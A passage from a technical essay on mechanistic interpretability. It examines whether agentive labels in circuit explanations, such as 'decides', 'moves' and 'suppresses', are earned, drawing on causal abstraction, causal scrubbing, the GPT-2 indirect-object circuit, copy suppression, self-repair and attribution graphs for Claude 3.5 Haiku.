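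When both pairs match, every term is 0. When neither pair matches, the result is 0 − 0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98. When only one matches, it is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. A positive result means "no", and anything else means "yes". The network discharges the judge by replacing it with two subtractions. It computes a − b and b − a, sets negative results to zero, and adds the two to get |a − b|.

Geiger, Harding and Icard report that researchers failed to match the algorithm to groups of individual units in a trained network, but succeeded after rotating the activations of a hidden layer. So some part of the network plays the role of "the first pair matches", but we still don't know the arithmetic the network uses to compute that value. The evidence shows that this part has the right effects, but if someone says it "judges whether the first pair matches", "judges" is still a placeholder for how it works.

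### Renaming the subtotal

If someone renames S "the part that decides the subtotal", the algorithm still sets it to a + b and then adds c. All its predictions stay the same, including 12 for the patch described above. The IIA also stays the same, because its definition doesn't refer to variable names. A high IIA is therefore evidence that P carries a value equal to a + b and that the output depends on this value in the expected way, but it is no better evidence for "decides" than for "stores" or McDermott's "G0034".

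If "decides" means something extra, for instance that the network could have done otherwise, that meaning should be included in the algorithm. For example, the network might sometimes add exactly and sometimes round to the nearest ten, depending on a variable R. Patching the part that holds R should then make the network round when it otherwise wouldn't. If it does, that is evidence for a choice between two procedures. But the evidence is for R and the rule that connects it to the subtotal, both of which a researcher can describe without saying "decide".

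A word like "check" can be harmless when the rule is given with it. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that certain maps "check" whether two hidden units are equal. Because they also give the formula, which is 1 when the units are equal and 0 otherwise, there is no checker left to explain.

Many agentive verbs also imply a standard of success. A person who checks a sum can miss an error, and it seems wrong to say that a part of a network checks anything if nothing it did could count as checking badly. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a similar condition on representation. For a part to represent a property, it isn't enough that the part carries information about the property and that the network uses that information. It should also be possible for the part to misrepresent the property.

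This condition is a problem for causal abstraction. Suppose that P holds a + b on every input except a = 7 and b = 8, when it holds 14 and the final answer comes out one too low. We would naturally say that P gets this subtotal wrong. But an algorithm in which S equals 14 on this input and a + b on all others fits the network perfectly, and under that algorithm P never makes a mistake. It therefore has a higher IIA than the algorithm in which S always equals a + b.

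To call the 14 an error, we have to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits slightly less well. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest some reasons to prefer it. The simpler algorithm might predict new cases better, or the larger system might tend to correct the wrong answer. These seem like good reasons, but they come from outside the interchange test. A researcher who says that a component "failed to notice" something needs reasons of this kind as well as a high IIA.

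### A single step called "solve"

The hypothesis about the adder had an intermediate step. A simpler algorithm would take the input, solve the problem and give the output, all in a single step. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that a causal model with just two variables, the input and the output, can represent any input–output behaviour. There is nothing between the two to patch, so testing this algorithm only tests whether the network gives the right answers. Every network that can do the task therefore passes the test for "solve", whatever method it uses.

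Giving "solve" a location in the network hardly helps. Someone could claim that the last layer holds the result of solving, and test this by patching that layer from a source run. The network would give the source's answer, as predicted, but so would almost any competent network, because the output is computed from the last layer.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give an example that shows how abstraction can turn an informative algorithm into an uninformative one. Bubble sort puts a list in order by comparing neighbours and swapping them when the larger one is on the left. Given 3, 1, 2, it swaps 3 with 1 and then 3 with 2, which leaves 1, 2, 3. Longer lists may need several passes. Under the theory, we can leave out the individual comparisons and keep only the list after each pass. We can also leave out the passes, and then we have a causal model that turns unsorted lists into sorted ones.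 This model is a correct abstraction of bubble sort, but it doesn't explain how the program sorts.

At the other extreme, a complete copy of the network is an equally useless description. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) observes that any circuit is an interpretation of itself. The copy passes every interchange test but is no easier to understand than the original.

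The theory offers some guidance about how detailed a description should be. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, about a bird trained to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, it is misleading to say that the crimson made it peck, because it would also have pecked at a scarlet one. This is a reason to give the color variable the values "red" and "not red" instead of listing shades, but it doesn't tell us how many steps to put between seeing the target and pecking.

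Researchers have to apply Cummins's standard separately, because causal abstraction does not test whether the smaller capacities are simpler than the whole and different in kind from it. For example, suppose a model spots mistakes in sums, and researchers propose an algorithm for it with one inner variable called "there is a mistake". They might find a part of the model that matches this variable with an IIA of 1. This would show where the model represents its verdict, but the rule that gets from the sum to the verdict would still be "detect the mistake", which is the ability they set out to explain.

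### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduces a related test that focuses on changes that should not affect the output. If P holds a + b, replacing its activation on (1, 2, 3) with its activation on (2, 1, 50) should leave the network's output at 6, because a + b is 3 in both cases. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the example of a node that supposedly detects whether the input is even. If it does, replacing its activation on one even input with its activation on another should not change the output.

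An idle part would pass this test, since nothing depends on its activation. Causal scrubbing therefore also replaces activations that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, and these replacements can come from any input. If some other part of the adder carried the subtotal, randomly replacing that part's activations would make the sums wrong. Redwood Research used the method to study how a small language model continues repeated text and how another model tells whether brackets are balanced.

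*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks causal scrubbing as more permissive than full causal abstraction, but causal scrubbing has the same limits with agentive verbs. The test uses "detects evenness" only to sort inputs into two groups, and any other name for the groups would lead to the same replacements. A hypothesis that mentions only the final answer would allow replacements between inputs with the same answer, so it would still pass if it used the word "solve".

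### Several explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) show in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that when one algorithm has a perfect IIA, others of its kind often fit too. So far we have assumed that none do. They studied networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

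A network can compute XOR in different ways. It could work out "a or b" and "a and b", and answer 1 when the first is true and the second is false. It could also work out "a but not b" and "b but not a", and answer 1 when either is true. Méloux and colleagues tried just two candidate algorithms on their network and found 159 alignments with an IIA of 1. Each algorithm had such alignments in more than one place in the network.

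They also tried looking for circuits first. They found 85 sub-networks that computed XOR perfectly on their own, each with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. In further experiments with small networks, fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Wider networks had more explanations. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates.

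The verb that describes a part of a model depends on the interpretation. The same unit might "detect that both inputs are on" in one interpretation and "detect that only a is on" in another. If both interpretations pass the test, a researcher who tried only one will have what looks like good evidence for that description, even though it is no better supported than the other.

These networks are tiny, and XOR has only four basic inputs, which leaves few ways to tell two algorithms apart. Language models handle vastly more inputs, which might rule out most of the alternative algorithms. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models could differ, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should explain why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

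A pragmatic reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues cite an earlier dispute as an example. Makelov and colleagues had warned that an intervention can activate a dormant pathway, which plays no part when the network runs normally, and so lead to an explanation that misdescribes the mechanism. Wu and colleagues answered, among other things, that such an explanation can still help people predict and manipulate the network.

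This seems right if the aim is to steer a model. It is less satisfying for someone who wants to know how the network computes XOR, because the two algorithms answer that question differently. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest explanation didn't single one out either, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a quite different account. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all the network's states and to justify leaving any component out. They also consider that finding a single explanation may be impossible. Physicists similarly have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different things but make the same predictions.

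*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes another option, a training method that pushes a network to realise a particular causal model. A researcher could use it to make P hold a + b, by training the network to answer 12 after the patch as well as 6 before it. They would then know where to look for the subtotal, although other alignments might also fit the trained network. The method doesn't help with a model that someone else has already trained.

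### When the map contains the ability

In the adder with units for S + c and S − c, recovering the subtotal took one addition and a division by two. The definition of causal abstraction also allows more complicated maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if researchers allow any reversible map between a layer's activations and a new set of coordinates, then, under some further assumptions, any algorithm for a task can match any network that performs it.

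The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that every layer has some pattern of activations that leads to each possible output. The layers must also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. The network with units for a + b/2 and b/2 + c violates the first assumption, because the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 0, 4) both set its units to 2 and 4. The subtotal is 3 for the first input and 2 for the second, so no map could recover it from the units. Sutter and colleagues argue that real language models come close to meeting the assumptions.

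The rough idea of the proof is that if every input produces distinct activations, a complicated enough map can identify the input from them and assign whatever value the algorithm would have at that point. When the researcher changes that value, the map can translate the change into activations that lead to the predicted output. For the adder, such a map could in effect look up a and b and add them itself. The researcher would then conclude that the network contains the subtotal, even though the map did the adding. This is close to a homunculus error, except that the unexplained ability is in the researcher's map instead of a part of the network.

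Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such maps can be learned. In one example from their simple language task, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". Their algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded the order in which the names appeared. With a non-linear map, they matched the algorithm almost perfectly to untrained models with random weights. They also matched it to small trained models that couldn't do the task. The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so the experiments covered cases that the proof does not.

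When the maps were limited to linear ones, such as rotations, the match was close only in the fully trained model, and it improved roughly as the model got better at the task. We would expect this if the maps were finding something the model had learned. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument for linear maps. The linear maps sometimes did better than the model itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

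The danger is limited in practice, because the proof shows that a suitable map exists but not that anyone could learn it from a reasonable amount of data. In one experiment with a different task, even the non-linear maps matched an algorithm only about half of the time, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps' limited capacity. When they trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed, apparently because it had learned something about the particular names instead of finding where the model represents their order.

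Researchers still have to judge how much freedom to allow the maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to think the model represents the relevant information linearly. Where there isn't, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that needs a non-linear map. But they mention some small networks, trained to repeat sequences, that clearly have non-linear representations, so a rule that permits only linear maps could miss real structure.

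### What else an explanation needs

Geiger, Harding and Icard connect the theorem to older arguments about computation, such as Searle's claim that his wall was running a word processor. If any network implements any algorithm under some map, then we seem to learn very little from the claim that it implements a particular one. They accept this result because even a bizarre map could in principle be used to control the network in terms of the algorithm, and they think this is enough for implementation. But they deny that every true statement about implementation is a good explanation.

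A good explanation, in their view, should also help us predict what the system will do in cases we haven't studied. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs match when the objects are shapes or faces. If she does this by comparing the objects in each pair and then comparing the results, we would expect her to succeed with arrows too, as long as she can tell up from down. If she can tell up from down but fails with arrows, the explanation was wrong or covered only part of her ability. A strange map fitted to shapes and faces might give no prediction about arrows.

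They cite some evidence that ordinary causal explanations of language models help in this way. Huang and colleagues studied variations on tasks such as deciding whether a price lies between two numbers, where the price might be in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Using only linear maps, they found that locating the causal variables helped predict when a model would get the new versions right. By the same standard, the map that failed on unfamiliar names explains little about how the model handles names, despite its high IIA on familiar ones.

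A researcher can still test the expectations that an agentive verb creates. Renaming S changes none of the algorithm's predictions, but a reader who learns that a part "checks sums" may expect it to work on longer numbers, or on sums written in words. If the part only compares digits in one format, that expectation is wrong, and trying the part on those inputs would reveal this. The results would show how widely the part does its job, but they wouldn't explain how it does it.

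Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold the steps inside an explanation to a stricter standard. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the activations that the explanation implies at each layer are also close to the model's actual activations. "Solve" can be perfectly faithful to behaviour, but it does badly on explanatory faithfulness because it implies nothing about most of the layers.

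They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. That is, an explanation should be about the network itself, refer to things that really exist in it, trace how causes produce effects inside it, and make claims that a test could refute. "P decides the subtotal" can meet most of these criteria. P is a real part of the network, and patching it could refute the claim that it matters. But the sentence doesn't explain how P gets its value, which the causal-mechanistic criterion seems to require.

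Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that each model has a single ideal explanation of its behaviour in terms of its own internal structure. This is hard to reconcile with the many explanations that Méloux and colleagues found. A defender could say that most of those explanations leave out units that are active in the full network, and so wouldn't match its activations layer by layer. But comparing an algorithm's steps with activations still requires a map between them, and Sutter and colleagues' result shows how much can depend on which map is chosen.

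Ayonrinde and Jaburi's most useful suggestion for the problem of "solve" may be that an explanation should be "runnable", like pseudocode that a programmer could turn into a working program. A program that consists of the instruction "solve" doesn't run until someone writes the code for solving. They also want explanations to be compressed in a way that helps people understand, which rules out both a full copy of the network and a table of every possible sum.

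Even so, whether a program runs depends on which instructions the computer already has. Many programming languages have a built-in command for adding a list of numbers, so "sum" would run without explaining how the network adds. To explain that, the program must use only instructions that the network itself can carry out. For a transformer, these are the multiplications, additions and other simple functions in its attention heads and MLPs. An explanation written in terms of these operations doesn't need words like "decide" or "check".

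## Heads said to move and suppress names in GPT-2

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is one of the best-known attempts to explain a language model's behaviour in terms of its attention heads. It studies how GPT-2 small continues a sentence with the right name. For example, after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". GPT-2 small dates from 2019, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, and is tiny by today's standards. Across 100,000 such sentences, it scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

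John is the subject of the sentence and Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues describe a three-step procedure that would solve it: identify all the names so far, remove any name that appears twice, and output the one that is left. A person could easily follow these steps, but an explanation of the network must also say which computations do the identifying, removing and outputting.

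### Seven classes of heads

Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that account for most of GPT-2's preference for the correct name, and sorted them into seven classes. Saying that a head "attends to" a position means only that it gives that position a high weight, though the phrase also makes the head sound like an agent.

| Class | Active at | Attends to | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | second "John" | first "John" | the position of the first "John" |
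| Previous token | "went" | first "John" | information that the token before was "John" |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | a signal that "John" is a repeat, and where it first appeared |
| S-inhibition | "to" | second "John" | a signal that turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | "to" | mostly "Mary" | a vector that raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | "to" | mostly "Mary" | a vector that lowers the logit of "Mary" |
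| Backup name mover | "to" | names, in various patterns | a vector that raises the logit of a name, mainly once the name movers are gone |

The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching. This form of activation patching replaces a head's output only along a chosen route, such as into the queries of the name movers. The replacement values came from sentences with three unrelated names, none of them repeated.

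The experiments also showed that S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") affect the name movers through two signals, the name "John" and the position where "John" first appeared, and that the position matters more. The position signal comes from the duplicate token and induction heads, which are said to "identify duplicates" but mostly pass on a location. When the researchers changed the position in these heads' output, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the name but kept its position, it fell by less than 8% as much.

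The label "S-inhibition" is easy to misread. These heads affect the output by changing where the name movers attend. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 instead described them as heads that identify the subject's name and "actively suppress its logit at the final position". But when Wang and colleagues patched the direct routes from each head to the output, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect, and the S-inhibition heads weren't among them.

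### What it takes to move a name

An attention head uses four matrices, but they always act in pairs, so we can multiply each pair together in advance. The query and key matrices combine into a QK matrix, which determines where the head attends. The value and output matrices combine into an OV matrix, which determines what it writes. Leaving out scaling factors, for a name mover at "to":

score for "Mary" = (vector at "to") · QK · (vector at "Mary")

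output = sum over all positions of weight × OV · (vector at that position)

If nearly all the attention weight is on "Mary", the head's output is roughly the OV matrix times the vector at "Mary". "Moves the name" then means that multiplying this output by the model's last matrix gives "Mary" a high logit. The head removes nothing from the position of "Mary", so "copies" would be more accurate than "moves".

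Wang and colleagues tested the copying directly by multiplying the vector at a name after the first MLP by a head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding matrix. For each of the three name movers, the original name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This shows that a name mover would copy almost any name it attended to.

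The OV matrix therefore explains how the head "moves" a name without appealing to a homunculus. It is harder to explain why the head attends to "Mary", because the query at "to" depends on the S-inhibition heads, and Wang and colleagues say they don't understand why those heads attend where they do.

### Induction heads

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) says induction heads "scan the context for previous instances of the current token", which makes them sound like small readers. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* calls the same process a match-and-copy operation. The model performed this operation when it continued "Mr D" with "urs".

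The QK and OV matrices can carry out all of this operation. For an idealised head acting on the tokens "D", "urs", "ley" and "D" from that example, we can assume that the vector at each position has one part for the current token and another for the previous token, which a previous-token head has filled in.

1. The QK matrix compares the current-token part at the final "D" with the previous-token part at every position. Say that a match scores 5 and anything else scores 0.
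2. Only "urs" has "D" as its previous token, so the scores are 0, 5, 0 and 0.
3. The softmax function turns these into a weight of 0.98 for "urs" and less than 0.01 for each of the others.
4. The OV matrix copies the current-token part, so the output raises the logit of "urs".

This is the clearest example of a discharged verb in the circuit. "Scan" stands for a set of multiplications done at every position at once, and the head doesn't need to recognise anything. If this account is right, the head should also work on meaningless text. Wang and colleagues confirmed this for two of their induction heads, which attended to the expected positions and raised the logits of the expected tokens in repeated sequences of random tokens. They didn't analyse the weights as fully as others had in toy models.

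After the second "John", an induction head would ordinarily raise the logit of "went", the word that followed the first "John". In the name circuit, the S-inhibition heads instead use the induction head's output as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not investigate how that works. We can explain how induction heads find the earlier "John", but the phrase "signals where John appeared" is still a placeholder for an unexplained mechanism.

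### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways, all using knockouts, which replace a head's output with its average over the sentences with three unrelated names.

*Faithfulness* measures whether the circuit can do the task alone. With every other head knocked out, the average logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. But a smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads came within 0.1, so a good score doesn't show that researchers have found all the relevant parts. The tests also left the MLPs in place, and the model can't do the task at all without the MLPs after the first layer.

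*Completeness* means that the circuit and the model stay similar when the same heads are removed from both. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough. A circuit with only one of them is faithful, but removing that mechanism breaks the circuit but not the model. For randomly chosen sets of heads, and for whole classes, the gap between the circuit and GPT-2 was small. When the researchers searched for sets that would make the gap large, they found one with a gap of 3.09, nearly as big as the model's original logit difference. They couldn't make much sense of these sets, which usually mixed heads from several classes.

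*Minimality* tests whether every head in the circuit contributes. For each head, they found a set of other heads such that, once that set was removed, also removing the head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. Some heads contribute very little by this measure.

These tests would give the same results if the classes were called A to G. Wang and colleagues also ran a test that bears on the descriptions. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift, and the model gave the wrong name the higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. The result supports the word "duplicate", although, as they admit, someone could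 have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit.

### How the negative name movers got a new name

Two heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (the first number is the layer), lowered the score of the correct name. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they help the model "hedge", since a confident wrong answer produces a higher loss in training. The label describes what the heads did on one kind of sentence, and "hedge" is a proposed purpose that doesn't explain what triggers them.

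*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found a more general pattern. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that token's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely.

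The phrase "detects the prediction" could easily hide a homunculus, so the researchers looked for the detection in the head's weights. When earlier layers predict a token, the residual stream contains that token's output direction, the vector that raises its logit. They fed each token's output direction into the query side of the QK matrix and representations of every token in the vocabulary into the key side. For 95.72% of tokens, the best match was the token itself. On the OV side, 84.70% of tokens were among the ten whose logits the head lowered most when it attended to them. The head "detects" a predicted copy because a predicted token's output direction gets a high score with an earlier instance of the same token.

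They then removed everything the head does except this. The remainder preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions, measured by how far the predicted probabilities moved. The check is unusually thorough, but it leaves about a quarter of the effect unexplained. They also say they can't explain exactly when, or how strongly, the head suppresses a copy.

The new account makes several predictions that "negative name mover" does not:

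- The head should act on words that aren't names. It lowers "Adobe" in a sentence about Adobe users' passwords, and "Beijing" in one about a university in Beijing.
- It should oppose induction heads, which also predict copies. On repeated random tokens, head 10.7 did this more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 small.
- It should do less when nothing earlier predicts a copy. If researchers remove the name movers, there is less for it to suppress, so the score of "Mary" should fall less than expected.

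McDougall and colleagues also found that the head makes the model less confident overall. Without its direct effect, GPT-2 small went from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. This fits the idea of hedging, but the lower confidence might be a side effect. McDougall and colleagues discuss several theories of why such heads form but don't settle on one.

The old label presented a result of the researchers' choice of sentences as a fact about the head. This was a mistake, but not a homunculus error, because lowering a name's score is much simpler than identifying an indirect object.

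### Whether "backup" names a mechanism

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the circuit to fail. Other heads now contributed more to the right answer, and the researchers called eight of them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these eight behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names, one attends more to the first "John", and one seems to attend to the subjects of clauses.

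"Backup" suggests a spare part that waits for a failure, and researchers later adopted an equally suggestive term, "self-repair", for the wider phenomenon, but neither term explains what causes the change. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that the model learns to cope without them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) later found, in *The Hydra Effect*, that layers compensate for one another even in models trained without dropout. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for this compensation, though it may still contribute to it in GPT-2.

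Copy suppression is one cause of the self-repair in the name task. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair to the two negative heads, which stop lowering the logit for "Mary" once the name movers stop raising it. The backup heads work differently. They attend less to a name when the name movers copy it, so removing the name movers makes the backup heads attend to it more. McDougall and colleagues could not fully explain this, because the backup heads seem to respond mostly to something other than the name's output direction.

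Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied several families of models on ordinary text and found that self-repair is usually partial and varies a great deal from one token to the next. One cause was the rescaling step omitted from the earlier description of a transformer. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final vector by a measure of its size. Suppose one head contributes 2 to a logit and everything else contributes 8. Removing the head should lower the logit from 10 to 8. But if removing it also makes the vector 5% smaller, dividing by the smaller number turns the 8 into about 8.4, and a fifth of the loss seems to have been repaired. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a removed head's direct effect on average.

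They also found neurons that normally cancel part of what an earlier head writes. If the head adds 1 to a logit and these neurons respond by subtracting 0.7, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda write that they at first assumed models were repairing themselves "intentionally", and that the rescaling result made them more cautious. Rescaling is division by a smaller number, which involves no intention. They also observed backup heads moving names on ordinary text without any ablation. When they gave these heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the heads began to move names in the original task too. This suggests that name movers and backup heads respond to a similar signal, and that the name movers usually remove it before it reaches the backup heads. Rushing and Nanda offer this as a speculative hypothesis, and note that induction heads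 don't seem to be backed up in this way.

A reserve that switches on after a failure should behave as usual until the damage is large enough. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this by weakening two of the name movers in steps, from their normal output towards the output they would give if the names were swapped. In seven of the ten later heads that could respond, including five backup heads, the contribution to the right answer rose roughly in a straight line as the name movers' signal weakened. Head 10.7 responded most strongly, about seven times as much as the next head. The response of the other negative head, 11.10, was curved, but it became nearly straight when they also controlled head 10.7.

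On this account, the later heads were already responding to the name movers in the intact model, and ablation only reveals it. The evidence is good for these heads but narrow, since it comes from ten heads in one small model, and the steps were too few to rule out every smooth curve other than a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation, but "a later part responds in proportion to an earlier one" could describe several mechanisms. They also give rescaling a much smaller role than Rushing and Nanda do. In their tests on true and false statements in four larger models, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined, though they measured it differently.

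"Self-repair" therefore names an effect, defined relative to what researchers expected an ablation to do. The mechanisms behind it include a division, a cancelled subtraction and a shift of attention, none of which requires detecting damage.

### What has held up

The name circuit's parts have held up better than the idea that GPT-2 has a single procedure for the task. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the indirect object or the subject came first. Name mover 9.9 was in both groups but received very different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", where the subject comes first, several heads added a signal marking "Kelly" as something like the second item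 in a pair, and head 9.9 attended to "Kelly" because it matched on that signal. When the indirect object came first, the signals were more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, so the wording is only suggestive, but the difference between the signals doesn't depend on it.

If this is right, "remove the duplicated name" is at best a summary of what happens. S-inhibition head 8.6 helps write the mark that matches "Kelly". Attention weights sum to one, so raising the weight on "Kelly" and lowering the weight on "Jack" can be the same operation.

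In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) compared circuits for variants of a task, such as sentences with two or three people. They tested seven pairs of variants of the name task in GPT-2 small. In six pairs, only one of the two circuits also worked on the other variant, and in the seventh neither did. For repeated sequences, the usual task for studying induction heads, both circuits worked on both variants in all three pairs tested, in GPT-2 small and in two much larger models. Induction, the ability with the clearest mechanism, also had the circuits that transferred best, though three pairs is a small sample.

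They also found that when a dataset mixes two unrelated tasks, the usual search can return a single circuit that is faithful to both. So a faithful circuit isn't necessarily a single mechanism, just as a perfect match with one algorithm didn't rule out others in the tiny logic networks.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested circuits in newer models, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, for two further properties. Consistency is whether the same parts matter from one example of a task to the next. Specificity is whether removing a task's circuit hurts performance on that task more than removing another task's circuit does. They used six tasks, including the name task, and two automated methods of scoring each part's importance. The ranges below cover the two methods.

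| | Heads and whole MLPs | Single MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a typical example's circuit that recurs in at least half of the examples | 78–89% | 4–5% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from removing a task's own circuit instead of another's | 1–5 percentage points | 27–29 percentage points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were thus consistent but barely specific, while circuits of neurons were more specific but less consistent. The neuron circuit for the name task was an exception, since removing it didn't change the model's accuracy on that task.

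This is a reason not to treat a circuit as the part of a model that does one task. It is weaker evidence about the labels of individual heads, because 14 of the 17 components shared by all six circuits in one Llama model were whole MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left out of their circuit, and because Li and Subramani didn't test GPT-2. But they found that components in the name task's circuit but not in another task's mattered little for the name task. A head important for completing these sentences may well have a more general job, as head 10.7 does.

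### The four questions

None of the 26 heads can identify an indirect object, so the circuit as a whole passes the second question, whether the named function is simpler than the ability. The verbs "move" and "suppress" do less well on the other questions.

"Moves" means "copies", and the OV matrix explains the copying. But the explanation of why the head copies "Mary" depends on S-inhibition heads whose attention nobody had fully explained. "Inhibits" is riskier because it leaves out what is inhibited. Replacing it with "changes the name movers' queries" loses no meaning and avoids GPT-5's mistake. "Suppresses copies" is backed by an explicit account of most of what head 10.7 does.

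"Backs up" fails the first question because it doesn't name a function the head performs in the intact model. If we call a backup head "head 10.2" instead, we no longer suggest that it exists in case something breaks, but we can still say that its contribution grows as the name movers' signal weakens, which is what the experiments measured.

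## Claude 3.5 Haiku: knowing an answer and planning a rhyme

The heads in GPT-2's name circuit do fairly simple things, and verbs such as "move" and "suppress" imply little more than that. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) use stronger verbs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They write that Haiku has circuits that let it "know the extent of its own knowledge", and that it plans the end of a line of verse before starting the line. Both claims rest on a method that traces features instead of attention heads.

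### A replacement model made of features

Because single neurons are hard to interpret, the researchers trained a second network to imitate Haiku's MLPs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes this network, which is called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features multiplies the residual stream at one layer by a learned vector. If the result exceeds a threshold, the feature is active and adds its own vectors to the imitated MLP output at that layer and at every later one. Training rewards accurate imitation and penalises having many features active at once. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features.

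Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model, which is an imperfect copy. In tests on a smaller research model, the best copy agreed with the original about the next token on only half of the prompts, though the test left out the easiest ones. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore correct the copy in two ways. They add back whatever the features missed, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. They also fix the attention weights and the rescaling factors at the values that the original model computed on that prompt. The corrected copy gives exactly the original's output, and features now affect each other in a very simple way:

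contribution of feature A to feature B = activation of A × weight from A to B

The input to B is the sum of all such contributions, including those from tokens and error nodes. If A has an activation of 2 and the weight is −1.5, A contributes −3, so it inhibits B. In an attribution graph, the features are nodes and the contributions are arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the least important nodes, and the researchers group features with related labels by hand.

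For example, Haiku correctly continues "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features and a group labelled "say a capital" then both raise the score of "Austin". To test this in Haiku itself, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is close to using an interchange intervention to test a hypothesis taken from the graph. The explanation breaks a two-step question into two simpler associations, although the graph also has arrows directly from Dallas to Austin.

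### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They drew the published cases from these successes, and estimate that even there they describe only a small fraction of what the model does. They present the cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts, and don't claim that the mechanisms are typical.

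A corrected copy can also match Haiku's output while computing it differently, so the interventions on the original model matter. The researchers chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects of the interventions, so they couldn't adjust their interpretation to fit the results. But some of the agreement between the effects and the graph is automatic, because the technique holds features at chosen values up to a certain layer, and effects before that layer have to match the graph. The researchers give most weight to changes in the model's final answer, where the technique doesn't guarantee agreement.

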